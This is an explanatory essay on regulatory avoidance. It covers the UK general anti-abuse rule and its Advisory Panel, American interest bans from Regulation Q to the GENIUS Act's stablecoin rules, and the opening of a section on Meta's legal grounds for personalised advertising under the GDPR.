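Judges can use a statute's purpose to defeat a tax avoidance scheme only where they can find that purpose. In 2011 the Court of Appeal let a taxpayer named Mayes keep the benefit of a scheme using life insurance bonds, because the rules on those bonds were largely mechanical and the scheme did not contradict any clear aim. Litigation is also slow. In 2004 UBS and Deutsche Bank paid bonuses in shares with artificial restrictions, because the law exempted some restricted shares from income tax. The Supreme Court did not rule against them until 2016, when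 it held that a restriction had to have a genuine business purpose.

### Disclosure as an early warning

Britain's disclosure rules of 2004 require promoters to report a scheme to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, if a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits and it has at least one of a list of features called "hallmarks". If the promoter is abroad and does not report the scheme, the client must. A company that designs a scheme for its own use must report it.

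HMRC's consultation paper *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) states that the purpose is to learn early how a scheme works and who uses it, so that ministers can change the law sooner. In December 2004 the government went further by announcing that it would backdate future legislation against schemes for avoiding tax on pay to the day of the announcement. Anyone who bought such a scheme afterwards knew that Parliament might cancel the benefit.

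In 2014 Parliament gave HMRC the power to make users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax before the dispute is over. This made the duty to disclose more useful to HMRC but gave promoters a stronger reason to avoid it. Some now redesign schemes to fall outside the hallmarks or offer weak arguments that the hallmarks do not apply. Disclosures have declined, and by the end of 2024 HMRC had used powers it gained in 2021 to force 48 schemes onto the register.

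### The Aaronson report

In December 2010 the government asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, whether Britain should have a general anti-avoidance rule. His remit, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2011), included keeping the law certain and the tax system attractive to businesses.

In his November 2011 report, Aaronson concluded that purposive interpretation, specific anti-avoidance rules and disclosure could not deal with some of the worst schemes, according to Tax Journal's *Anti-abuse rule will safeguard centre ground responsible tax planning says Aaronson*. But he opposed a rule against all avoidance because it would threaten responsible tax planning unless taxpayers could get clearance in advance, and a clearance system would in effect let HMRC decide how much planning was acceptable. He therefore proposed a narrow rule for highly artificial schemes.

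According to Mondaq's *The GAAR Study* (2011), he also worried that, without a general anti-avoidance rule, judges were stretching the meaning of tax statutes to defeat schemes they disliked, which made the law less certain for everyone else.

### How the test works

The rule is in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*. HMRC must first identify a tax advantage, which can be a relief, a repayment, a lower tax bill or a delay in paying tax.

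The advantage must then come from "tax arrangements", meaning arrangements for which it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. HMRC does not have to prove what the taxpayer had in mind. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) describes this as a deliberately low threshold, and many ordinary decisions meet it.

Most of the filtering happens at the last step, where HMRC must show that the arrangements are abusive. They are abusive if, given the tax law that applies, entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The Act directs attention to three circumstances in particular:

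- whether the results fit the principles and policy aims of that law;
- whether the arrangements include contrived or abnormal steps;
- whether they are meant to exploit shortcomings in the law.

One sign that tax arrangements may be abusive is a tax loss much larger than the economic loss, if Parliament did not expect that result. It counts in the taxpayer's favour if the arrangements follow an established practice that HMRC had accepted.

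Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test because it repeats the word "reasonable". The judge decides whether anyone could reasonably regard the scheme as reasonable. If so, HMRC loses, even if the judge thinks the scheme was unreasonable.

A hairdresser who opens a salon can trade alone, join a partnership or set up a company, and may choose a company to pay less tax. That choice could count as a tax arrangement, but it is not abusive because the law plainly allows it. HMRC contrasts this with a company that wants to sell its past losses to an unconnected company with taxable profits. Parliament passed specific rules to prevent such sales, and HMRC considers that nobody can reasonably defend complicated transactions designed to get around them.

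The guidance also limits which views count as reasonable under the rule. HMRC excludes the view that Parliament should draft its laws properly and that taxpayers may exploit any mistakes, however sincere or eminent the person who holds it. This view is the main argument for the Duke of Westminster's approach. Without the restriction, a scheme's promoter could nearly always find a respectable lawyer to defend the scheme.

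If the arrangements are abusive, HMRC adjusts the tax to a "just and reasonable" amount. This is usually the tax due on what the taxpayer would most likely have done otherwise, which is not always the most heavily taxed alternative.

### The panel and the penalty

When a taxpayer contests the case, HMRC cannot finally apply the rule until it has obtained an opinion from the GAAR Advisory Panel. The panel's government web page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, lists six members, including the chair. The members are independent of HMRC, although its commissioners appoint them. The chair chooses three members for each case. These three can find that the arrangements were a reasonable course of action, that they were not, or that there is not enough information to decide.

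Under the terms of reference published by the GAAR Advisory Panel (2018), members give their own opinion on whether the conduct was reasonable. A judge has the harder task of deciding whether anyone could reasonably think it was. A court must take the panel's opinion into account but can disagree with it. If three independent experts find a scheme reasonable, HMRC would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could reasonably think so. An opinion against the taxpayer is weaker evidence, because other sensible people might disagree with the panel.

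The panel also approves HMRC's main guidance on the rule, and courts must consider that guidance too. HMRC can apply one opinion to many people who used equivalent arrangements, so it does not have to refer the case of every user of a mass-marketed scheme to the panel.

At first the rule had no penalty of its own. Parliament added one for arrangements made on or after 15 September 2016, set at 60% of the tax advantage that HMRC cancels. Suppose a scheme would save £100,000 in tax and the promoter charges £20,000. If the only risk is having to pay the original tax, a buyer who cares only about money comes out ahead on average when HMRC's chance of defeating the scheme is below 80%. With the penalty, that threshold falls to 50%.

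That calculation leaves out interest and other penalties, and it assumes that HMRC wins by using the GAAR. If HMRC defeats the scheme under ordinary tax law, the 60% penalty does not apply. Taxpayers can also escape it by giving up the advantage before HMRC refers their case to the panel.

### The family company and its employee trust

In February 2025 the panel gave opinions on three cases of inheritance tax planning with essentially the same facts. Ross Martin's *GAAR opinion IHT planning using an employee trust*, a summary by a tax advice firm, describes the steps:

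1. A woman set up a company with members of her family as directors.
2. She transferred property and cash to the company in return for shares.
3. The company created a trust for its employees, with an initial contribution of £100.
4. She gave her shares to the trust, and later died.

Inheritance tax is generally charged at 40% above a tax-free allowance, but section 28 of the Inheritance Tax Act 1984 exempts gifts of shares to employee trusts that meet certain conditions. If the scheme worked, an estate with £5 million above the allowance would save £2 million in tax by moving that £5 million into the trust.

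Parliament had tried to prevent families from using the exemption this way. The trust could not benefit anyone who owned 5% or more of the company, or anyone connected with such a person. But the trust deed treated the woman's relatives as no longer connected with her after she died. They could then receive money from the trust because, as directors, they counted as employees.

HMRC argued that the scheme had no purpose except to avoid inheritance tax. The company had no employees outside the family and had done little business. The taxpayers agreed that saving tax was the main purpose but said that Parliament had offered the relief freely and HMRC had to apply the law as written. They also said that HMRC's delays had held back the business.

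The panel accepted for its purposes that the gift fell within section 28, so it had to decide whether using the exemption this way was reasonable. It found the law's purpose in parliamentary debates, where the restrictions were explained as a way to stop family wealth building up in such trusts for the benefit of relatives. Setting up a company and an employee trust could each be reasonable, but here the combination looked contrived to get around those restrictions. The panel concluded that this was not a reasonable course of action.

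The same kind of scheme has come before the panel repeatedly. The panel dealt with a similar one in 2020 and rejected another in January 2026 (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2026). Another opinion of the same date covers a variant that used an existing company (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2026). Cases can take years to reach the panel, so these repeats do not necessarily mean that people ignored the earlier opinions.

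### The record so far

The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect. Three more followed that year, and Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) notes that two of them involved companies rewarding key employees through sales of gold bullion. These schemes resembled the earlier payments in fine wine, but HMRC could now use a general rule against them.

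Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived employment schemes. Later opinions bring the total to at least 26. HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can keep the taxpayer anonymous, so the panel may have given more.

Almost all of the GAAR panel's opinions have favoured HMRC. In 2019 a minister told Parliament that every one so far had done so. *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers*, a later report in Taxation, describes an exception. It concerned arrangements that avoided the tax closely held companies pay on loans to their owners that remain unpaid more than nine months after the year end. The panel thought the arrangements went against the law's policy and exploited a shortcoming in it, but still found them reasonable, so exploiting a loophole is not enough by itself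 to make an arrangement abusive.

The panel also advises on penalties for people who enable avoidance. In an opinion on one such case, given on 29 July 2026, the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) found that schemes splitting workers' pay into two payments to disguise part of it were unreasonable.

It is hard to tell how much avoidance the rule deters. HMRC estimates that avoidance schemes marketed to individuals cost about £1.5 billion in 2005–06, compared with about £0.5 billion more recently. It also reports that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly abandoned avoidance. But other measures began at about the same time as the rule, including the demands for early payment and "follower notices", which press taxpayers to settle after HMRC has won a similar case. AAT Comment, an accountancy publication, put the number of follower notices at more than 9,000 in the year to March 2017,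 before the panel had published any opinions.

The number of disclosures is not conclusive either, because it falls both when promoters give up and when they stop reporting. HMRC thinks 20 to 30 organisations still sell schemes, mostly ones that disguise pay. About 36,000 people used a scheme in 2022–23. HMRC says these schemes fail under ordinary law, so the GAAR adds little to the legal case against them, and the harder task is stopping promoters who ignore the rules and hide behind offshore companies. Measures that HMRC (2025) published in November 2025 target those promoters, for example by ordering other businesses to stop supplying them.

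### Objections and replies

Opponents of broad clauses argue that people should be able to work out their tax from the law before they act. The law firm Macfarlanes objected that the draft rule had replaced Aaronson's test of artificiality with one of reasonableness, which could reach normal tax planning. The firm added in *The GAAR* (2012) that HMRC's guidance could not remove the uncertainty, because HMRC regarded avoidance as inherently unreasonable. The rule has no clearance system of its own, so taxpayers cannot simply ask HMRC in advance whether it will apply.

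The main safeguard for taxpayers is the double reasonableness test, which protects any arrangement that informed people could reasonably defend. HMRC also has to prove that an arrangement is abusive. In The CFO's *The GAAR report* (2011), Bill Dodwell of the accountancy firm Deloitte feared that the rule might "migrate into the centre ground" of sensible tax planning, although he doubted the value of any investment that made sense only for tax reasons.

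Published opinions suggest that this has not happened, as most concern owners taking money out of their own companies. Because the opinions cover such similar cases, advisers learn little from them about less obvious ones. Tax Adviser complained that its readers needed a wider range of opinions and suggested that HMRC might be using the rule too little.

Some critics object that the rule gives HMRC, the tax authority, too much power. HMRC writes the guidance, appoints the panel and decides which cases to refer, and taxpayers cannot ask for an opinion themselves. Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) argues instead that the panel's members come from firms and companies that tolerate avoidance more than the public does. The panel's run of opinions in HMRC's favour is some evidence against this second complaint. But HMRC presumably refers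 only its strongest cases, so the record is not decisive, and it is also poor evidence that the panel favours HMRC.

Others think the rule is too narrow. The accountant and campaigner Richard Murphy wanted a general principle against avoidance. His *Why the UK needs a general anti-avoidance principle (GAntiP)* (2012) argued that Aaronson's version would not work. HMRC concedes in its guidance that the rule cannot reach many of the multinational tax arrangements that had angered the public shortly before Parliament passed it, because those arrangements relied on established international rules. However, HMRC uses the GAAR more often than the number of panel opinions suggests. By 2021 it had sent more than 3,700 notices applying those opinions to taxpayers.

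### The American and Indian versions

In 2010 Congress wrote into statute the "economic substance" doctrine, which American courts had developed after *Gregory*. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty for failing the test is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts, and good-faith reliance on a lawyer's opinion is no defence. The United States has no equivalent of the British panel. American courts examine what changed for the taxpayer, while British judges must also consider what Parliament wanted, which allows for reliefs that people would use only to save tax.

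India enacted a general anti-avoidance rule in 2012, but foreign investors objected and the government delayed it until April 2017. India's panel has more power than the British one, because its directions bind both the taxpayer and the tax authority. The rule took years to produce a prominent case. In October 2025 the panel ruled against a restructuring in the Hinduja business group that had reduced tax by about 2.8 billion rupees, according to Mondaq's *GAAR panel terms Hinduja Group demerger an impermissible avoidance arrangement*. The company has begun a legal challenge and says that a tribunal had approved the restructuring.

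India's government had promised that the rule would not apply to income from selling investments made before April 2017. The Supreme Court read that protection narrowly in a case involving the investment firm Tiger Global. On 31 March 2026 the tax board amended the rules to restore it, as EY's *CBDT amends Income Tax Rules to clarify GAAR grandfathering provisions* (2026) explains. The amendment did not change the court's other holding, that judges can disregard a transaction under older, unwritten anti-avoidance principles, so tax officials can still pursue a case without going through the panel that was supposed to protect taxpayers.

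## Bans on paying interest, from bank deposits to stablecoins

American law has twice banned financial firms from paying interest on money that people keep for everyday use, first in bank accounts and later in stablecoins. Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers promise to buy back at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Both times, customers began to receive interest from a firm that the wording of the ban did not cover.

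### Ceilings on deposit interest

After thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress banned interest on checking accounts and told the Federal Reserve to cap the rates banks paid on savings, which it did in Regulation Q. Many lawmakers believed that banks had bid too much for deposits and then made risky loans to cover the cost. Some also wanted small-town banks to lend at home instead of leaving spare money with big-city banks that paid interest on it. In 1966 Congress extended the caps to savings and loan associations, which lent mainly to home buyers.

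For about thirty years the caps caused little trouble, because they were usually higher than the rates banks wanted to pay. Then inflation pushed up market rates. In 1981 a bank could pay at most 5.25% on an ordinary savings account, while three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, yielded about 14%. Prices rose by about 10% that year, so money in these accounts lost value. Wealthier people could buy Treasury bills, but most small savers could not, because in 1970 the Treasury had raised the minimum purchase from $1,000 to $10,000, partly to keep their money in savings institutions.

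The first money market fund opened in 1971. It pooled small sums, lent them at market rates and passed on the interest. Much of the money went into bank certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more, which regulators had exempted from the caps so that banks could compete for large corporate deposits. Through the fund, small savers earned a rate that no bank could legally pay them directly. The caps did not apply to the funds because they sold shares and took no deposits, even though many let customers write checks. Their assets grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to more than $180 billion at the end of 1981.

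A savings bank in Worcester, Massachusetts, found a way around the ban on interest-paying checking accounts. It let customers draw on their savings with a "negotiable order of withdrawal", which they could hand to a shopkeeper like a check. The state's highest court allowed this in 1972. Congress restricted these NOW accounts to Massachusetts and New Hampshire from 1974, then let banks nationwide offer them from the end of 1980.

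Regulators first tried smaller changes, such as a six-month certificate with a rate tied to Treasury bills and a $10,000 minimum deposit. In 1980 Congress decided to phase out the caps over six years. In 1982, 11 years after the first money market fund, it told regulators to let banks offer an uncapped account that could compete with those funds. The new accounts took in more than $300 billion within a few months, much of it from the banks' own lower-paying accounts.

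The change hurt savings and loan associations, which had made long-term mortgages at low fixed rates and now had to pay market rates for deposits. Hundreds failed in the 1980s, although risky lending and weak supervision also contributed. The ban on interest for business checking accounts lasted until 2011. Until then, banks "swept" companies' balances into interest-paying investments every evening and returned the money in the morning.

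### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane called this kind of contest the "regulatory dialectic". The name comes from the philosophical idea that a thesis provokes its opposite and the clash produces something new. In Kane's version, a rule imposes a burden, the people who bear it find ways to avoid it, and regulators respond with a new rule that starts the process again.

In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), Kane argued that regulated firms adapt faster than their regulators, and that lightly regulated newcomers adapt faster still. A firm loses money every day that it fails to adapt, while an agency has to notice the problem, agree on a response and perhaps wait for a statute.

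The gain from avoiding a cap also varies with market interest rates. When market rates were half a percentage point above the cap, a saver with $5,000 gave up $25 a year by staying at the bank, hardly enough to justify the trouble of moving. At a gap of nine points, the loss was $450. Computers also made it much cheaper to run thousands of small accounts. These changes explain why savers put up with the same kind of rule for decades and then moved their money within a few years.

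Kane's model explains why avoidance starts better than it predicts how it ends. Regulators can respond with another rule, but with Regulation Q they removed the cap, and with it the reason for avoidance. The model still suggests that a ban on interest is likely to come under pressure when market rates are high and someone outside the ban can pass them on at low cost.

### How interest reaches stablecoin holders

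The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) defines a payment stablecoin as a digital asset that is issued for payment or settlement and that its holder can redeem for a predetermined fixed amount. The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act, or GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of coins. The reserves can be cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities maturing within 93 days and a few similar assets. Most of these pay interest, which the issuer earns.

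The GENIUS Act (*119th Congress Public Law 27*) also bans issuers from passing on that interest. No American or foreign issuer may pay a holder "any form of interest or yield", in cash, tokens or anything else, "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of the coin. Supporters of the ban wanted to stop stablecoins from drawing away the deposits that banks use to make loans.

Customers still receive the interest through exchanges, the companies where people buy, sell and store digital assets. An exchange brings customers to the issuer and receives part of the reserve income in return. When Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, first sold shares to the public in 2025, it disclosed that its reserves had earned about $1.7 billion in 2024 and that it had paid about $900 million to the exchange Coinbase.

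Suppose, with invented figures for everything except the customer's rate, that someone keeps $10,000 of a stablecoin on an exchange and that the reserves earn 4%:

1. The issuer earns $400 in a year.
2. It keeps $20 and pays the exchange $380 for distributing the coin.
3. The exchange pays the customer $350 in "rewards" and keeps $30.

The customer receives most of the interest, although the issuer has paid the customer nothing. The $350 is based on the rate of up to 3.5% that Coinbase offered on USDC in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026). The average American savings account paid 0.38%, or $38 on the same sum.

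That comparison slightly overstates the exchange's advantage, because it sets one firm's top rate against an average that includes large banks paying almost nothing. Some banks pay several times the average, and money market funds also pass on market rates. Exchange customers have no federal deposit insurance. Consumer groups, which usually oppose the banks, have sided with them on this question because customers may mistake rewards for interest on an insured account.

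Banks can now legally pay 3.5%, which they could not do in 1981. Paying that rate would raise the annual interest bill of a bank with $1 billion of savings deposits from $3.8 million to $35 million. Even if customers were about to withdraw a tenth of the deposits, the bank might lose less by letting them go than by raising the rate for everyone. The caps of the 1970s restricted banks while their unregulated rivals grew, but the stablecoin ban restricts banks' rivals, and banks are asking regulators to enforce it strictly.

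### The proposed presumption

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks, will regulate most of the largest issuers. The OCC's *GENIUS Act Regulations* (2026) summarises the detailed rules it proposed for them in February 2026.

The agency expected issuers to try to pay interest through other companies. In the full text of the proposal, the OCC (2026) explained that it could not list all the possible arrangements, or even most of them, because they would change over time. On the other hand, a bare prohibition could leave the market uncertain. It therefore proposed a rebuttable presumption. The OCC would assume that an issuer was breaking the ban if two conditions held:

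- the issuer had an arrangement to pay interest or yield to an affiliate or a "related third party";
- that company, or an affiliate of the related third party, had an arrangement to pay interest or yield to the coin's holders solely for holding, using or keeping it.

A related third party was either anyone who paid interest to holders as a service on the issuer's behalf or a white-label partner, meaning a company for which the issuer produced a coin or whose brand the coin carried. An issuer could rebut the presumption by sending written evidence that, in the OCC's judgment, showed the arrangement neither broke the ban nor tried to evade it.

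The proposal allowed a shop to independently give a discount to customers who paid with stablecoins, and an issuer to share profits with an unaffiliated white-label partner. The presumption arose only if the partner then paid holders for keeping the coin. The OCC would judge all other arrangements case by case, and a separate clause would have forbidden anything the agency found to be an evasion.

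The presumption was narrower than some summaries suggested. *OCC Proposes Stablecoin Issuer Regulation, Finalizes Rule on National Trust Banks Authority* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described it as covering an issuer's arrangements with "a third party". An independent exchange that traded many coins and set its own rewards was neither an affiliate nor a white-label partner, so it would have triggered the presumption only if it paid holders on the issuer's behalf. The exchange and issuer could argue that the exchange was spending its own income. The issuer's payment to the exchange also had to count as "interest or yield", which they could dispute by calling it a distribution fee.

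So the presumption would have been strongest against arrangements that were easy to identify, while the main existing one, between a large issuer and a large exchange, would have remained open to argument. An issuer could also have switched to relationships the rule did not name, which is partly why the OCC kept its power to act against evasion.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence does not settle a case. Suppose the OCC reviews 100 arrangements, 60 of them disguised interest and 40 genuine payments for something else, and the evidence settles 70% of each kind correctly. That leaves 18 disguised and 12 genuine arrangements in doubt. The OCC would block all 30, including the 12 genuine ones, if the issuer bears the burden, and would have to allow all 30, including the 18 disguised ones, if the OCC bears it.

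The better outcome depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the disguised payments would drain local banks, blocking 12 harmless schemes may be justified. If the fear of deposit losses is exaggerated, the presumption mostly suppresses useful products. A presumption works best when it targets relationships in which most arrangements are disguised interest.

Presumptions are usually justified on the grounds that the regulated party holds the evidence. That reason is weaker here than in tax, because the OCC licenses issuers and can examine their books without going to court. The threat of having to prove a scheme's purpose may also deter issuers before any review, but it can deter cautious firms with good products as well as firms with something to hide.

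### What the final rule allows

The OCC received about 328 comments on its proposal and issued the final rule on 21 October 2026 without the presumption. The agency explained that the presumption could have been both too broad and too narrow, according to another law firm's account, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Finalizes Rule Implementing the GENIUS Act* (2026). The final rule simply repeats the statute's ban and takes effect together with the Act on 18 January 2027.

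News reports differed on what this meant for exchanges. The Associated Press report published by ABC News said exchanges could pass on any earnings from the coins to customers. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) reported that exchanges could not offer rewards simply for holding, using or keeping stablecoins.

Neither report matches the wording of the ban, which applies to issuers and does not mention exchanges. An exchange therefore does not break the ban by paying its own customers, even just for keeping a balance. But the issuer may break it by paying holders through the exchange. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC noted that indirect payments may fall under the ban, for instance when an agent pays holders on the issuer's behalf. The OCC also kept its power to act against evasion.

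Whether a reward is lawful can therefore depend on a contract the customer never sees. If an issuer pays an exchange a fee for every coin on its platform and requires it to pass 90% on to holders, the exchange looks like the issuer's agent. If the exchange receives the same fee unconditionally and chooses to spend it on rewards, the issuer has a much better defence. Yet the customer may receive the same amount either way, and both firms may understand what the fee is for. For that reason the OCC has warned that it will look at the substance of a payment if its stated purpose seems nominal.

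The word "solely" creates a similar difficulty. An issuer might pay customers for holding a coin and logging in once a month, then argue that the payment was partly for logging in. The British anti-avoidance rule for tax is harder to escape in this way, because it applies even if a tax advantage was only one of the main purposes. The American ban applies only if the holding, use or retention of the coin is the sole reason for the payment, so the OCC has to disregard flimsy extra reasons. Morrison Foerster thinks rewards for buying particular products carry less risk, but the OCC did not declare any category of payment safe.

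Instead, according to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), the OCC will review arrangements when issuers apply for a licence and afterwards through ordinary supervision. Applicants must still describe their arrangements and expect questions about them, so they carry some of the burden that the presumption would have imposed. But the Act gives the OCC only 120 days to decide on a substantially complete application, and if it misses that deadline, the application counts as approved. The OCC can refuse only if it finds the applicant's activities unsafe or unsound on grounds set by the Act, such as being unable to meet its requirements, and it must explain a refusal in writing. Once an issuer has its licence, the OCC has to find any violation itself.

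The agency is starting with a standard and expects to propose a clearer rule when it has seen enough arrangements, which avoids guessing at schemes that nobody has yet designed. The drawback is that firms learn what is allowed mainly from decisions on other firms' arrangements, and the OCC may not publish all of those. Rewards programmes also continue to grow in the meantime, and a later ban would be harder to impose if millions of customers came to rely on them.

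### Did Congress mean to leave exchanges out?

Bankers think the final rule defeats the purpose of the ban. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, said it would let crypto platforms carry on as before "despite Congress's clear intent to protect local lending". It is hard to see why Congress would forbid issuers to pay interest but let them pass the same money to the same customers through an exchange. The Act also explicitly lets regulators write rules to prevent evasion of these requirements, which suggests that lawmakers did not want regulators to stop at the literal wording.

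The crypto industry replies that Congress deliberately limited the ban to issuers, and that the same Act regulates exchanges separately as a different kind of business. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, argued that the OCC's presumption went beyond what Congress intended. The law firm Dechert also wrote in *GENIUS Act* that the proposal would "meaningfully extend" the ban beyond the statute's wording.

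The Act's wording gives the industry's position some further support. Another paragraph of the same section forbids issuers to pledge or reuse their reserves "either directly or indirectly". In its proposal, the OCC relied on that phrase to conclude that Congress meant to bind the custodians who hold reserves for issuers. The interest ban has no such phrase, so a court might infer that Congress chose not to cover indirect conduct there, although the OCC could still rely on the power to prevent evasion.

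In August 2025, after the Act passed, banking groups wrote to Congress asking it to close "loopholes" that could allow backdoor payments of interest. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that they wanted Congress to do this by legislation instead of leaving it to regulators. The request is some evidence against the claim that the existing wording already forbids the practice, but it is not conclusive, because lobbyists often ask for a clearer law even when they think they would win under the present one.

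The rewards that exchanges pay are a loophole if Congress meant to keep interest from stablecoin holders altogether and overlooked the exchanges, but an intended exemption if it knowingly left exchanges free to pay them, perhaps as part of a bargain to pass the bill. The law's wording favours the industry and its evident purpose favours the banks, so the OCC had some room to choose. A broad presumption would have carried more legal risk, because American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

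The size of the danger to banks is also uncertain. Banks have warned that rewards could drain trillions of dollars of deposits, but money spent on stablecoins can return to the banking system. If an issuer uses a new customer's $10,000 to buy Treasury bills, the seller of the bills probably deposits the money in a bank. But the money may have moved from a small local bank to a large city one, so local lending could shrink even if total deposits barely changed. The new deposits may also be less stable, because large corporate deposits leave faster in a crisis than household savings.

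### The CLARITY Act

Congress has been working on a second law that would settle the question. The CLARITY Act, a broad bill on regulating crypto markets, has passed the House of Representatives. According to Roll Call, the Senate's version would give regulators a year after enactment to define which rewards are allowed. Rewards would have to be for genuine activities or transactions and could not be "economically or functionally equivalent" to interest on a bank deposit.

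That test depends on what the customer receives, not on which company pays it. A payment that rises with the customer's balance and holding period looks like deposit interest, so the issuer and the exchange would gain nothing by rewriting their contract.

Assuming that regulators read the test in this way, the three approaches would treat some common arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | OCC proposal, February 2026 | OCC final rule, October 2026 | Senate version of the CLARITY Act |
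|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer pays holders for keeping the coin | Banned | Banned | Banned by the GENIUS Act |
| White-label partner shares the issuer's income and pays holders for keeping the coin | Presumed banned | Case by case | Probably not allowed |
| Independent exchange shares the issuer's income and pays customers for keeping the coin | Case by case, unless it pays on the issuer's behalf | Case by case | Probably not allowed |
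| User earns fees for supplying coins to a trading pool | Case by case | Case by case, with a lower risk | Allowed |

The last row shows what firms might try next. In a liquidity pool, users deposit two or more coins so that others can swap one for another, and they share the trading fees and sometimes extra incentives. The bill lists supplying liquidity as an example of a permitted activity. It is a real service, and users can lose money by providing it with volatile coins. But a pool of two dollar-pegged stablecoins whose prices rarely move carries much less risk. An exchange could place customers' idle balances in such a pool with one click and pay them a steady 3.5%, mostly through incentives. Whether regulators treated those payments as equivalent to interest would depend on how closely they examined the source.

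The bill also has what Roll Call calls a "regulatory circuit-breaker". Regulators could forbid rewards they had previously allowed if community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets) lost deposits on a scale that had a "substantial detrimental impact". This is a form of adaptive regulation in which the trigger is an observed effect, so Congress can permit rewards without first deciding whether the banks' forecasts are right.

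The trigger would be hard to use well. Small banks lose deposits for many reasons, including higher rates at money market funds and customers moving to larger banks, so regulators would have to work out how much of the loss came from stablecoins. They would also have to decide how large a loss counts as substantial. By the time they had enough data to be confident, much of the money would already have moved. Switching off the rewards might not bring the money back to the same banks, and could prompt many holders to redeem their coins at once.

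The bill had stalled in the Senate when the OCC published its final rule. Steve Gannon, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, suggested that the circuit breaker might reassure people worried about the OCC's decision, and that Congress might pass a slimmed-down version of the bill in the session after the November elections. If the bill is not law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

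## Meta and the European rule on consent to personalised advertising

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles information about people in Europe, so it leaves companies less room than the American stablecoin ban does to act through a firm that the law does not name. Its central requirement, that people consent freely, is a general standard rather than a precise rule. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has tested that standard since 2018. It has given three successive legal justifications for choosing advertisements by tracking what people do, and has continued to show such advertisements throughout.

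### The lawful grounds

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Under Article 6, an organisation may use personal data only if it has one of six grounds. Three of them concern legal duties, threats to life and public tasks, which rarely help an advertiser. The others are:

- consent, where the person agrees to a specific use of the data;
- contract, where the organisation needs the data to carry out a contract with the person;
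- legitimate interest, where the organisation needs the data for a lawful purpose of its own and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose.

A bookshop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel (contract) and may check orders for signs of fraud (legitimate interest), but it would normally have to ask before giving an advertiser a list of what the customer reads (consent). Companies have reason to prefer the first two, because people can refuse consent.

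Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people can withdraw it at any time. When authorities judge whether consent was freely given, they must look closely at whether the company made a service conditional on a use of data that the service does not need. The law's preamble adds that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse "without detriment", and that its freedom is doubtful where one side has much more power than the other. The text does not explain how much detriment is too much, or whether having to pay a price counts as detriment. The company always has to prove that its legal ground for using the data is valid, a burden that the American regulator considered placing on stablecoin issuers.

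### Who applies the standard

Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) has its own data protection authority, and Germany has several. A company that works across borders deals mainly with the authority where it has its European headquarters, which for Meta is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members are the heads of the national authorities, decides by vote. The lead authority must then adopt the result.

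The EDPB decides what the GDPR requires in a dispute, but it cannot amend the regulation, whereas the Basel Committee can revise its own rules. It also publishes non-binding opinions and guidelines. In exceptional cases it can order final measures quickly, at the request of a national authority that has already taken provisional measures in its own country. The maximum fine for using data without a lawful ground is 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

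### Contract, 2018 to 2023

Meta used to rely on consent. Just before the GDPR took effect, it changed its terms of service and asked users to click "I accept" or lose access, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. Meta argued that the click made a contract for a personalised service, including personalised advertising, and that it needed people's data to deliver that service. On the day the law took effect, an Austrian and a Belgian user, helped by the privacy group noyb, complained that Meta was in effect still asking for consent and was forcing people to give it.

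Meta's switch from consent to contract as its legal basis looks like regulatory arbitrage, since the data and the advertisements stayed the same. Yet the Irish authority agreed with Meta in principle, because the GDPR does not rank the legal grounds for processing data and the authority thought personalisation was central to what people agreed to when they joined. The weakness of the argument is that the company writes the contract. A bookshop could promise its customers "books and a profile of your reading habits" and then claim that it needed the profile to fulfil the contract.

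Ireland proposed to fine Meta only for failing to explain its legal basis clearly, by at most €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram. Ten of the 47 authorities concerned objected, most importantly to the use of contract as a legal ground. On 5 December 2022 the EDPB decided that behavioural advertising was not a core part of the services and that Meta had no lawful ground for it. Ireland adopted this outcome on 31 December and announced it in January 2023. It raised the fines to €210 million and €180 million and gave Meta three months to comply, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023).

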